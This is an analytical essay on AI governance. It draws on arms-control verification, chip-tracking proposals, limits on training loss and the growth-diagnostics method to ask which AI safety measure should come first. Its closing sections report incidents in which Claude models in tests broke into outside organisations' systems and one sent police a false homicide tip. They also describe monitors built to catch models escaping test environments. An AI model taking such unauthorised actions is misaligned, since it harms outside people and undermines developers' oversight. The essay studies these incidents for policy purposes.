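| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water | The checks: both sides could already detect such tests from a distance |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | The spread of nuclear weapons | Some of the checks: the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) dated from 1957, but wrote its detailed inspection rules for the treaty after it took effect |
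| SALT I, 1972 | Launchers for long-range missiles | The checks: satellites could count launchers |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | All biological weapons | The ban: no inspection system followed |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | All chemical weapons | The text, then an inspectorate, which states spent four years preparing before the ban took effect |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, 1996 | All nuclear tests | The text, then a monitoring network, but the treaty is still not in force |

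In 1963 and 1972, negotiators chose limits they could verify with the checks they had. They left underground nuclear tests out of the 1963 treaty because they could not agree on the inspections needed to tell a test from an earthquake. As a result, the limits were not always the most useful ones. Both sides kept testing underground, and after SALT I in 1972 they fitted more warheads to each missile.

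The other treaties do not support a simple rule. After signing the ban on biological weapons, the Soviet Union secretly ran a very large programme to make them. But good checks are not enough to produce an agreement. The test-ban network has detected every North Korean nuclear test, and the United States and China have still not ratified the treaty.

Negotiators can also reduce the exposure by dividing a bargain into steps. Suppose an agreement is worth 10 to each side, but whoever goes first loses 15 if the other side doesn't follow through. If they divide it into ten equal exchanges, going first risks only 1.5 at a time, and a side that stops after the first exchange gives up further gains of 9. The temptation to renege returns at the last exchange, when there are no later gains to lose. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the two sides destroyed their missiles over three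 years and kept inspecting each other for another ten.

States could divide an AI agreement in a similar way, for example by opening a tenth of their largest data centres to inspectors at a time. The value of this would depend on what the inspectors could find out.

### Which checks exist

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Samar Ansari of the University of Chester sorts 20 proposed mechanisms into four classes by readiness. Some are usable now, some need engineering but no new research, some are plausible but have no working prototype, and a few are only ideas, such as a cryptographic lock that would keep a large training run from starting until several governments had signed.

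The table shows which mechanisms Ansari thinks fit each use best.

| Use | Main mechanisms | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Self-regulation by companies | Cloud billing records, refusing service to customers | Usable now |
| Domestic regulation | Billing records, identity checks on customers, software that recognises training runs, licences | Mostly usable now or soon |
| Agreement between two states | Tracking where chips are, proof of what a chip is running, controls on exports and chipmaking equipment | Mixed |
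| Treaty among many states | Inspections, counters inside chips, proof of how a model was trained, off-switches | Inspections now, most others after years of research |

Tracking a chip's location is one of the more advanced ideas for verification. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,500 kilometres away. A few dozen servers could cover the world and, by one estimate, would cost less than $1 million to set up and run over several years.

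Proof of training is much less mature. The developer would save copies of the model as it trained, with a record of the data, and an inspector would rerun a few segments of the training to check whether the results matched. Nobody has yet made this secure and efficient enough for the largest models.

Software can already recognise AI training from power use and network traffic with 95% accuracy, but only when the operator isn't trying to hide it. Even 95% may be too low for a treaty. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 computing jobs are training runs, and the software misses 5% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the other jobs. It would flag 95 training runs and 495 other jobs, so about five out of six alarms would be false. Inspectors would have to investigate every alarm, in a country that might not want them there.

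States may not need perfect hardware, however. A government with a good laboratory could probably defeat the protection on a single chip, but Ansari doubts that it could do so on thousands, one at a time. The aim would be for tampering to leave evidence that inspectors could find later, as it does with IAEA seals. A back door that a government added during design or manufacture would be a more serious threat, because it would affect every chip produced.

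The research that Ansari wants governments to fund instead of legislating early will take time. The paper cites an estimate that controls inside chips would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and another 4 years to reach enough chips. If work began now, the controls would come into wide use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. They depend on a few companies making nearly all advanced chips, and Ansari thinks the leverage this provides could fade by about 2032 on pessimistic assumptions, or 2036 on optimistic ones. States that waited for the best checks before agreeing to anything might no longer be able to require them.

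These ratings are one researcher's reading of public documents, and intelligence agencies or chip companies may be further ahead. They are also slightly inconsistent, because Ansari lists secure areas inside chips among the domestic tools that are ready or nearly ready, but says elsewhere that they need more research. Still, it seems true that most of the checks that need the least trust between states do not work yet.

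### From advance notice to approval

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes starting with domestic regulation and adding stronger checks over time. Companies would first tell their government about planned frontier training runs. Later they would submit a risk assessment, perhaps a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, like those required for nuclear power stations. Eventually a regulator might have to approve each run in advance, as with rocket launches.

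Data centres would also move from reporting to inspection. In one proposal Belfield describes, an auditor would send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor would learn whether the chip was in use, but not what it was computing.

An international agency would grow out of the national institutes that already test models. It would agree on safeguards, monitor compliance, and only then try out inspections. A separate agreement on chips would begin with a registry, then add random audits and, later, special hardware. States without certified regulation could not import advanced chips, which would give them a reason to join.

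This path avoids the problem of 1946 for a while, because the early steps require each country to control only its own companies. Belfield accepts that the institutions may take "years or decades", but argues that each one creates pressure to close loopholes and build the next. The American record is not encouraging. A 2023 executive order required companies to report large training runs, but a new administration revoked it in January 2025, four months after the date on Belfield's paper.

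Belfield also assumes that computing power will continue to drive progress, and says the proposals would be much less attractive if better algorithms or training spread over many sites changed that. Kaplan's account of Anthropic's 2026 models, most of which used less than 10^26 operations, suggests that this assumption has already weakened.

### The case for halting first

Campaigners who want to stop the development of superintelligence put the prohibition much earlier. *A Narrow Path* (2024), by Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI and co-authors, proposes three phases. Countries would immediately pass laws meant to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years, including bans on AI that improves AI. They would then create international institutions to stop rivalry between states from undermining those laws. Work on powerful AI that people can control would come last.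 The American bill to ban superintelligence has a similar starting point.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, published a draft treaty in 2025 that combines the halt with verification. A coalition led by the United States and China would cap the size of training runs, track chips and verify how they are used. People could keep the AI tools they already had. The institute thinks the plan would be technically sufficient if states adopted it now, but it also thinks advances in AI could make the plan less effective.

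The best reason for haste is that waiting for better checks could make the thing they have to find much smaller. If training a dangerous model takes 90,000 chips today, and the requirement falls by two-thirds a year, the same model will take 10,000 chips in two years, and they will be easier to hide. The danger may also arrive before the checks are ready. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive worries that a swarm of badly behaved AI agents could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. Chips with built-in meters will take far longer than that to become common.

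Those who want verification first reply that a halt without checks rewards cheaters. The blogger josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, argues that it does not work for one country to slow down alone, even though 64% of Americans in an October poll thought AI was developing too fast. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

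This is a good objection to a national halt that other countries ignore. It is weaker against the draft treaty, which includes checks from the start. With the treaty, the disagreement is about how good the checks must be before the limits take effect, and that depends on what the treaty allows. Inspectors can easily confirm that a data centre has no power. If a data centre is allowed to keep running existing models, they have to distinguish that work from training, which is possible today but may become harder as the two become more alike. A complete shutdown would be easier to verify than the milder halt the institute proposes, but far harder to get anyone to accept.

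### What developers would have to measure

AI companies face a smaller version of the same problem. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss (perplexity is another way to express it) to support the proposal for common limits based partly on that measure. Twelve days later, Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply and argued that loss alone is not enough to pace the industry.

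The clearest evidence comes from models with similar losses but very different abilities. These approximate figures are from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A lower loss means better prediction. A rule against a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Such a rule would give companies a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems.

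Companies could also manipulate their measured loss, which depends on the probability that a model gives to the text that actually comes next. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never uses the letter Z. It would give zero probability to any text containing one, so its measured perplexity would be infinite, but it could be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but perhaps not a subtler one. Each company also currently measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare how fast the figures fall but not the figures themselves.

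Kaplan would therefore combine several measures, including general ability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. These measures are closer to what people fear, but they are harder to define and more of them depend on judgement.

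Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily build a shared test set, and that companies could adopt a loss limit now and amend it as problems appeared, rather than wait for a perfect measure. They worry more that companies would keep discovering better training methods without using them, so that AI could improve very quickly if the limit ended or somebody broke it. They would still accept the limit, because the delay is valuable unless the later surge does more harm than the extra time does good.

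The recent pace of progress supports their view. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, find that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since. If developers agreed on a limit 0.05 below today's level, they would reach it in less than four months at the new rate, compared with more than two years at the old one. They could therefore pass the limit during a year spent improving the measure.

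Somebody also has to check what the companies report. Amodei makes this the first step of a three-step plan. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's, democratic countries would then coordinate, and global coordination would follow. The steps need not happen strictly in that order. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own and has begun working with such evaluators. In 1946 the United States, then in the lead, wanted other countries to open up before it gave anything away, whereas here a leading company has opened up first. It can do so because admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than slowing down alone.

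In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should police itself at all, and notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares. The objection has some force because Anthropic could redact most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its October assessment. Evaluators inside American companies would also do little to reassure China unless China could send some of its own or trusted the people who chose them.

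### What governments have agreed so far

In September 2026, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments. The White House said the next exchange would take place by November, and called the subject "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

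These measures need little verification because neither side gives up anything that the other could secretly keep. They resemble the hotline that Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in June 1963, about six weeks before they signed the partial test ban. The hotline shows that rivals can begin with measures that require little trust while they argue about inspections, though it probably did not cause the test ban.

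Countries would need a stronger incentive to accept a limit on AI development. The main incentive in Belfield's plan is access to advanced chips in return for inspections. Amodei wants the United States to seek China's cooperation on safety while keeping its export controls, which would withhold that access.

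## How do economists find the constraint to fix first?

Under McKinnon's rule, every country starts by opening trade. In *Growth Diagnostics*, Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005) proposed choosing the first step separately for each country. The three Harvard economists had seen similar reform packages succeed in some countries and disappoint in others. They also thought that governments lack the staff and political support to pursue many reforms at once. They therefore advised governments to look for the binding constraint, the obstacle whose removal would help most now, and leave other reforms for later.

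They considered four other strategies and rejected them all. Removing every distortion at once would certainly do good, but no government knows all of them or can remove them all. A government could make whatever reforms it can, but the theory of the second best shows that not every reform helps. It could choose reforms for their good side effects on other distortions, but economists can seldom predict those effects. Or it could follow a fixed order, cutting the largest distortion to the size of the next largest, then cutting both, and so on, but the largest distortion may hardly matter. A heavy tax on foreign loans, for example, does little damage where few businesses want to borrow.

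### Direct effects and side effects

Hausmann and colleagues treat a distortion as a gap between what an activity is worth to society and what it is worth to the people who decide whether to do it. A tax on investment creates such a gap, and so does an invention that rivals can copy for nothing. If τⱼ is the gap in activity j, and u is the welfare of the average person, a small change in τⱼ changes welfare by:

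du/dτⱼ = −λⱼ + Σ λᵢ · ∂(μᵢˢ − μᵢᵖ)/∂τⱼ

- λⱼ is the direct effect, the welfare gained per unit by slightly reducing distortion j, ignoring all other activities. It has a minus sign because a larger distortion lowers welfare.
- μᵢˢ and μᵢᵖ are what a little more of another activity, i, is worth to society and to private decision-makers.
- The sum covers the side effects. It adds up how distortion j shifts the gap in each of the other distorted activities, weighting each shift by that activity's own λ.

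Economists call λ the shadow price of a constraint, meaning the gain from loosening it slightly. It may differ from market prices. If a state rations electricity at a price of 10, and a factory could earn 50 from one more unit, the shadow price of the ration is 40.

One of the paper's examples, with invented numbers added, shows how the two effects combine. A country has tariffs on steel and cars. Cutting the steel tariff by one point brings a direct gain of 5. But cheaper steel makes the protected car factories more profitable, so the country builds more cars that it could import for less. If this widens the gap in carmaking by 0.5 and λ for cars is 4, the side effect is a loss of 2, leaving a net gain of 3. If λ for cars is 12, the side effect is a loss of 6, leaving a net loss of 1.

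Hausmann and colleagues advise governments to choose the reform with the largest λ, arguing that a large direct effect will probably outweigh the side effects. In the losing case above, this rule would have had the government start with cars, which had the larger λ. The formula partly supports their argument. If steel has the largest λ, every other activity has a smaller weight in the sum, so the side effects can outweigh the direct effect only if the other gaps widen by more than one point in total for each point cut from the steel tariff. In an economy with many distortions, the other gaps could widen by more than that, so the rule improves the odds of a gain but doesn't guarantee one.

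### From low investment to its cause

Nobody can list every distortion in an economy, let alone calculate its λ. Hausmann and colleagues therefore work backwards from slow growth, using a standard model:

growth = σ[r(1 − τ) − ρ]

Here r is the return on investment, τ is the share of that return investors expect to lose to taxes or expropriation, and ρ is the cost of finance. σ measures how readily people put off spending when saving earns a higher return. Suppose an investor could build a factory that returns 15% a year, but expects to lose 40% of that return. The investor would keep 9%, so would not borrow at 12% to build it. The problem could be the low return, the expected loss or the interest rate.

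The economists turned this into a decision tree that starts from low private investment.

| Main branch | Narrower problem | Possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Low returns | The investment would produce little for anyone | Poor geography, too few skills, bad infrastructure |
| Low returns | Government failures stop investors keeping what they earn | High taxes, corruption, weak property rights, an unstable currency or budget |
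| Low returns | Market failures stop investors keeping what they earn | Rivals copy new ideas, or an investment pays only if others invest too |
| Costly finance | The country cannot borrow cheaply abroad | High perceived risk, heavy existing debt, restrictions on foreign capital |
| Costly finance | Businesses cannot borrow cheaply at home | Low domestic saving, inefficient banks |

The analyst starts with the main branches, looks for evidence against each, and moves down the one that survives.

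### Why Brazil and El Salvador needed different advice

Brazil and El Salvador both made major reforms in the 1990s but invested little and grew slowly afterwards. The paper's evidence points to different causes in each country.

| | Brazil | El Salvador |
|---|---|---|
| Average growth, 1998–2003 | 1.4% | 2.6% |
| Investment in the 1990s | 20.8% of GDP | 17.4% of GDP |
| Real lending rates, 2001 | Highest of 16 Latin American countries | Lowest of the 16 |
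| Banks' net interest margin | 11.5% | 3.7% |
| Foreign debt | 460% of exports (1998) | Less than 30% of GDP |
| Returns to education | Among the highest in the region | Below the regional average |

Brazilian businesses had more good projects than they could finance, and they borrowed at very high rates. The country had already borrowed about as much abroad as lenders would allow, and its economy grew when foreign money was easy to get and slowed when it was not. In El Salvador, credit was cheap and banks had more money than local customers wanted to borrow. When Salvadorans abroad began sending home much more money, domestic saving fell by almost as much and investment did not rise.

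Hausmann and colleagues concluded that Brazil needed to save more, perhaps by cutting generous public pensions. A better business climate would make investment more attractive but supply no money for it, so it would mostly raise interest rates. They even thought higher taxes might help growth if the government could not cut spending. The World Bank had given Brazil nearly the opposite advice in 2002, stressing the investment climate.

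For El Salvador, economists ruled out several causes. Taxes were low, the currency was stable, and institutions were good for a country at its income level. Recent improvements in infrastructure had done little for investment elsewhere in the economy. The remaining explanation was a shortage of profitable new ideas. El Salvador had lost its cotton industry, and coffee was in crisis. Too few people try new crops because a farmer who discovers that one grows well pays for the experiment, while the neighbours can copy the discovery for free.

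This diagnosis is less convincing than Brazil's because it rests mainly on eliminating alternatives. The evidence would have looked much the same if the analysts had overlooked or underrated an obstacle. In 2011 a joint study by the American and Salvadoran governments named crime as one of El Salvador's main constraints, although crime had barely featured in the 2005 diagnosis.

### Four tests

Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner (2008), in *Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice*, offered analysts a more systematic way to judge the evidence. If a constraint binds, four things should be true:

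- **Its price is high.** Brazil's lending rates pass this test for finance, and El Salvador's fail it.
- **Changes in it move the outcome.** Brazil's growth rose and fell with the supply of foreign money. El Salvador's investment did not respond to the money sent from abroad.
- **People pay to get round it.** African companies buy generators because the public electricity supply is unreliable. Holiday resorts in the Dominican Republic pay for their own security and infrastructure.
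- **Those who need it least thrive.** Hausmann's illustration, reproduced in the World Bank's *Dani Rodrik on camels and economic growth*, is that the Sahara has many camels and very few hippopotamuses, which suggests that water is what limits animal life there.

India is a more practical example of the last test. In *Getting Out of the Rut*, Leipziger and Zagha (2006) asked how the country could grow so fast with such poor infrastructure. They found that growth was fastest in industries that depend little on public infrastructure, such as software and medicines, or that are large enough to build their own, such as steel. Smaller industries that employ many workers grew much more slowly.

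Each test can mislead when used alone. A high interest rate may mean that savings are scarce, that borrowers often default or that banks face little competition. The last test also gives a reason to doubt business surveys, because the companies that most need a missing input may have closed or never opened. In Malawi, some firms without their own power supply shut down. Yet studies of Burundi and Namibia cited a lack of complaints from businesses as evidence that infrastructure was not the problem.

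### The record since 2005

In 2005, the World Bank tried the method on 12 cases, from Armenia to Thailand, with the economist Barry Eichengreen as an independent check. Some teams changed their recommendations after discussing the results. But Leipziger and Zagha, who both worked at the Bank, reported that some teams had been less rigorous than others and that it was too early to judge the method. They agreed with the Nobel laureate Michael Spence that finding a binding constraint was more a "disciplined art" than a science.

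In *Beyond the Financial Crisis*, Lejarraga (2009) compared 15 African studies, four of them unfinished. None identified a lack of finance as the main constraint, and only two identified a lack of skills, because extra education brought low returns in most of the countries. The finding on skills was useful because most national plans for reducing poverty concentrated on education.

Analysts most often named infrastructure, especially electricity, as the binding constraint. Lejarraga counts it as binding in nine countries, but the individual country entries list it as binding in seven and as likely to bind soon in Malawi and Tanzania. The evidence for it was also weaker. Analysts had no good measure of the value of a slightly better power supply, so some may have chosen infrastructure because they had ruled out everything else. They also left out the cost of fixing it. A power station that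 brings benefits of 100 for a cost of 80 is a worse place to start than a change in transport rules that brings 40 for a cost of 5. Lejarraga suspects that improving regulation might often have been better value.

Other development agencies took up the method quickly. A list on Rodrik's website, *Non-comprehensive list of published Growth Diagnostics reports*, includes 44 reports published between 2005 and 2015 by the main development banks, the International Monetary Fund and several governments. The Millennium Challenge Corporation, an American agency that gives large grants to selected poor countries, uses a version called constraints analysis to help decide what to fund. Liberia's 2013 analysis identified electricity and roads as constraints, and its 2015 grant funded both. An evaluation of that grant could show whether Liberians got more reliable power, but not whether power was the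 right constraint to fix first.

Popularity is also poor evidence that the method works. *diagnosis everything* (2009), a blog post by a government economist, reports that Lant Pritchett, who helped develop the method, attributed its rapid spread to the lack of credible alternatives. The blogger found the theory persuasive but doubted that anyone had tested it or could test it. A proper test would compare countries that removed the diagnosed constraint with similar countries that removed a different one. But few governments follow a diagnosis that closely, and growth changes for many other reasons.

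Pritchett suggested an easier check, which Lejarraga describes. If a constraint binds, even a modest reform that loosens it should noticeably change the economy. A government could therefore try a small reform and see whether the economy responds. If it doesn't, the government might still have chosen the right constraint but the wrong remedy. Rodrik (2010), in *Diagnostics before Prescription*, treats the remedy as a separate decision. To open closed economies, for example, Chile reduced import barriers, South Korea subsidised exports and China set up free-trade zones.

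Economists still use the term "binding constraint", though sometimes loosely. Notes from a Center for Global Development meeting on growth call state capability "a binding constraint on growth" without naming a country. That may be true of many places, but treating one constraint as binding everywhere is close to giving the universal advice that Hausmann and colleagues wanted to replace.

### Can analysts make anything look binding?

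In the poorest countries, roads, schools, courts and banks are all bad, and an analyst can find evidence that each is a constraint. The government economist thought it almost impossible to rule any of them out. Rodrik concedes that the evidence will rarely identify a single constraint, but says it can often shorten the list considerably. When senior World Bank economists discuss South Africa in a course at Harvard, they quickly dismiss most of the commonly suspected constraints, such as poor governance and bad infrastructure, and usually settle on expensive labour and uncompetitive exports. Rodrik leads those discussions, though, so his influence may partly explain why they agree.

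The African studies support a modest version of this reply. According to Lejarraga's entries, eight of the 15 singled out one broad category of constraint, six singled out two, and the study of Tanzania singled out none. But a category such as "government failures" covers anything from taxes to civil war, so a government would still have much to decide.

Poor data make it easier to reach a convenient answer. Prices are the main evidence for a shadow price, and Lejarraga warns that they are unreliable in economies with many distortions. If the government caps interest rates, for example, credit can be both scarce and cheap. In their study of Mongolia, *Growth Diagnostics for a Resource-Rich Transition Economy*, Ianchovichina and Gooptu (2007) argue instead that the method is useful precisely where data are too poor to estimate shadow prices. They have a point, since an analyst can count generators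 without any price data, but indirect evidence leaves more to the analyst's judgement.

Judgements about Bolivia, one of the World Bank's pilot cases, differed widely. *Applying the Growth Diagnostics Approach* (Calvo, 2006) concluded that investors feared losing their returns to political conflict, financial instability and weak courts. About 80% of bank deposits and loans were in dollars, and money worth 4% to 5% of GDP appeared to be leaving the country each year.

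Leipziger and Zagha doubted that fear of expropriation was the main obstacle in Bolivia. If it were, they argued, the investments people did make would earn high returns, and money would go into services and small businesses, which governments do not expropriate. They saw no evidence of either. They also pointed out that Bolivia had grown in the mid-1990s, when foreign capital was plentiful, and suggested that it might have experimented with too few new industries.

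Calvo attributed that growth to privatisation, low world interest rates and booms in neighbouring countries, which drew in money despite the risks. Services were among the fastest-growing industries, which Calvo considered typical of countries with nervous investors, who prefer businesses that pay off quickly. Calvo and the two sceptics applied much the same test to the same part of the economy and reached opposite conclusions. Calvo also claimed only that the evidence could not rule out this explanation. A diagnosis needs to show more than that, because several explanations may fit the same evidence.

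Dixit (2007), in *Evaluating Recipes for Development Success*, suggests a Bayesian procedure, in which analysts estimate how likely each cause is and update their estimates as evidence comes in. Suppose high interest rates have an 80% chance of appearing if finance is the binding constraint, and a 20% chance if it is not. After seeing high rates, an analyst who was 50% confident that finance was the problem should be 80% confident. One who started at 20% should be only 50% confident. The two still disagree, but the procedure shows that this is because they started with different estimates, not because they interpret the evidence differently.

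### Constraints that interact or come later

According to Lejarraga, Dixit has also argued that a country may need to loosen several constraints at once. Shadow prices can hide this. Suppose a factory needs one unit of power and one unit of road capacity for everything it makes, and has 10 units of each. Adding only power or only road capacity would not raise output, so both shadow prices are zero, but adding both would. An analyst who tested each constraint separately could wrongly rule out both. The economist Anthony Venables has proposed replacing the tree with a grid of constraints, so that analysts do not eliminate causes too early.

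Hausmann and colleagues allow for interactions in the second half of their formula, but they think economists can rarely estimate them. They therefore look for a direct effect so large that the interactions matter less. This is reasonable when one obstacle stands out, as savings did in Brazil. It is much less helpful when two complementary measures are missing and neither would do much alone.

The most valuable reform may be politically impossible. Lejarraga describes a proposal by David Booth and Dirk Willem te Velde to consider each reform's likely gain together with its chance of political success. A reform worth 10 with a 10% chance would then rank below one worth 4 with a 50% chance. Some economists would rather keep the two analyses separate, so that guesses about politics do not distort the technical advice.

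The method also focuses on the constraint that limits growth now, and growth can change which constraint matters most. The Dominican Republic grew by 4.8% a year in the 1990s after fairly modest reforms, helped by tourism and export factories that operated under special arrangements. Weak bank supervision mattered little at first, but the banks grew with the economy and had enough influence to block stricter rules. When they failed in the early 2000s, the government took on losses worth more than 20% of GDP.

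Leipziger and Zagha credit China, South Korea and Vietnam with anticipating bottlenecks in skills and infrastructure and starting work on them. *Diagnostics for Industrialisation* (Lippolis, 2022) similarly recommends combining growth diagnostics with more forward-looking methods. The IMF's advice to start early on slow reforms, such as bank supervision, serves the same purpose.

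## Can the same method choose which AI safety measure to put first?

Growth diagnostics starts from one outcome, slow growth, and works back to its cause. An AI version needs an equally definite outcome. Based on the Illinois law's definition of catastrophic risk, it could be preventing a frontier model from harming more than 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage.

Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco did not draw a decision tree for AI, so this one is an inference. If a model did that much harm, perhaps nobody knew how to make it safe, or its developer knew how but had too little reason to do it. Outsiders might still have stepped in, unless they could not see the danger or the authorities lacked the power or skill to act.

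| Obstacle | What would be true | Where to start |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Even a careful developer could not make the model safe | Safety research, or limits on building such models |
| Incentive | Developers know what to do but save the time and money | Liability, insurance or penalties |
| Visibility | Nobody who would act finds out in time | Monitoring, incident reports, outside testing |
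| Authority | Officials find out but cannot act, or act badly | Legal powers and trained staff |

### When the weakest point should come first

Whether to start with the worst obstacle depends on how the obstacles combine. Suppose officials can stop a dangerous model only if four steps all succeed. The developer must notice the danger (probability 0.9) and report it (0.8), and an agency must understand the report (0.2) and act in time (0.7). Suppose instead that two independent barriers protect the public from a model, and one stops 0.8 of harms and the other 0.2. The table shows what happens if a government raises one of these numbers by 0.1.

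| | Before | Add 0.1 to the weakest | Add 0.1 to the strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four steps: chance that all succeed | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two barriers: share of harms that get through | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.08 |

In the chain, the government should start with the weakest step because it has the highest shadow price. A step's shadow price is the overall chance of success divided by that step's own chance, which gives 0.50 for the weakest step and 0.11 for the strongest. With barriers, the shares that get past each one multiply (0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16). Stopping an extra 0.1 at the stronger barrier halves the share that gets past it, while doing the same at the weaker barrier cuts the share by only an eighth.

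But an extra 0.1 may not cost the same in both places. Catching half of the harms a good filter still misses could be much harder than slightly improving a poor one. If the same money would halve what gets past either barrier, 0.08 gets through whichever one the government improves. So neither weakest-first nor strongest-first is a reliable rule for barriers.

Barriers may also fail together. If the weaker barrier stops only harms that the stronger one already stops, 0.2 gets through instead of 0.16, and improving the weaker barrier helps only if it starts to catch harms the stronger one misses. This seems a real danger when both barriers rely on the same assumption, such as that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use.

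AI safety probably involves both structures. A developer's training, filters and containment work like barriers, while the official response works like a chain. Suppose a developer's safeguards stop 80% of harms and the four-step response stops 10% of the rest, so 18% get through. Fixing the weakest step in the response would lower this only to 17%, while raising the safeguards to 90% would halve it to 9%. A government could therefore correctly identify the weakest step in its own response and still miss the larger reduction in harm. It may have little choice, though, since it controls its own agencies far more directly than a company's safeguards.

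### Knowledge and incentive

There were enough accidents at AI companies in 2026 to roughly apply the four tests for a binding constraint: its price, the effect of changes in it, what people pay to get around it, and how well those who need it least are doing.

The best evidence that knowledge is missing comes from a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, which gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately turned on internet access, as it normally did at the time, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general releases. Training alone therefore did not keep this model within bounds, but the result does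 not show how often a model with its safeguards on would do the same.

Anthropic is also working around the problem. In October it turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a system that watches for a model trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly getting online, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. These measures let a company carry on without a model it can trust to stop, much as buying generators lets African companies carry on without reliable grid power.

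The work that relied least on the model's restraint also seems to have gone best. Anthropic searched recent tests it had run on unreleased models in its own sandbox, a walled-off computing environment, and found no case of a model breaking out to reach systems it should not. The models used some faulty settings but compromised nothing outside the sandbox.

Yet this also means people already know one way to prevent such accidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models got into outsiders' systems without permission. All four happened in tests built by the same partner, which told the model it was in a simulation with no internet access when a faulty setup had connected it. A correct setup would have prevented the break-ins, though better alignment research might also have produced a model that noticed the problem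 and stopped. Containment is only a partial answer because customers want agents that can use the internet, and for those agents the missing knowledge matters more.

The evidence on incentives is more ambiguous. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing some releases and pausing some training, but that neither was stopping. The companies are evidently willing to make some sacrifices. This test depends on how much more they would have to sacrifice to be reasonably safe, which nobody outside the companies knows.

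Anthropic reviewed 141,006 past evaluations only after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and found three break-ins by its own AI already in its records, according to Defense One's *Anthropic confirms its AI breached 3 organizations during testing* (2026). It presumably could have looked earlier. Either it had too little incentive to, in which case a penalty for undetected incidents would have helped, or the possibility had not seemed worth checking until it happened to a competitor, in which case a shared system of incident reports would have helped.

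### What the false police tip shows

On 18 July 2026, during an automated test, Claude Haiku 4.5 reached a website where the public can send tips about unsolved murders to the Philadelphia police. It filled in the form, writing that it recalled seeing someone near the scene who matched the description, although the site gave no description. Anthropic disclosed the case on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), along with others in which models ran commands on outside servers or reached restricted data. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

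The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Detection took much longer than reporting, according to the dates in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on 7 or 8 October, 9 or 10 days later. A 72-hour reporting deadline that ran from discovery would have shortened the delay by about a week. Illinois's deadline would probably not have applied, because nobody was hurt.

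So outsiders could not see the problem, but for most of that time the developer could not either. A duty to report incidents makes a company pass on what it knows, while a duty to monitor its models, with records that an inspector can check, would give it more to report. Judging by these dates, monitoring could have helped far more than reporting.

The case also shows how barriers fail. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but the instructions did not rule out sending forms. Training did not stop the model, and monitoring missed it. The tip was kept from investigators by a safeguard that nobody had put there to catch an AI company's tests. The website's records had it marked as spam, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

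Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content for its task, though it says further analysis may change this view. It would therefore be wrong to treat the tip as evidence that the model was trying to deceive the police. The case is also weak direct evidence about catastrophes, because a company might watch its hacking tests much more closely than a routine exercise on random web pages. But the January break-in, which did involve a hacking test, went unnoticed for longer.

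### What outside review changed

Anthropic found that January case in August, while it was collecting transcripts to share with METR, the independent evaluator. Its first search, which relied on an AI agent, had missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

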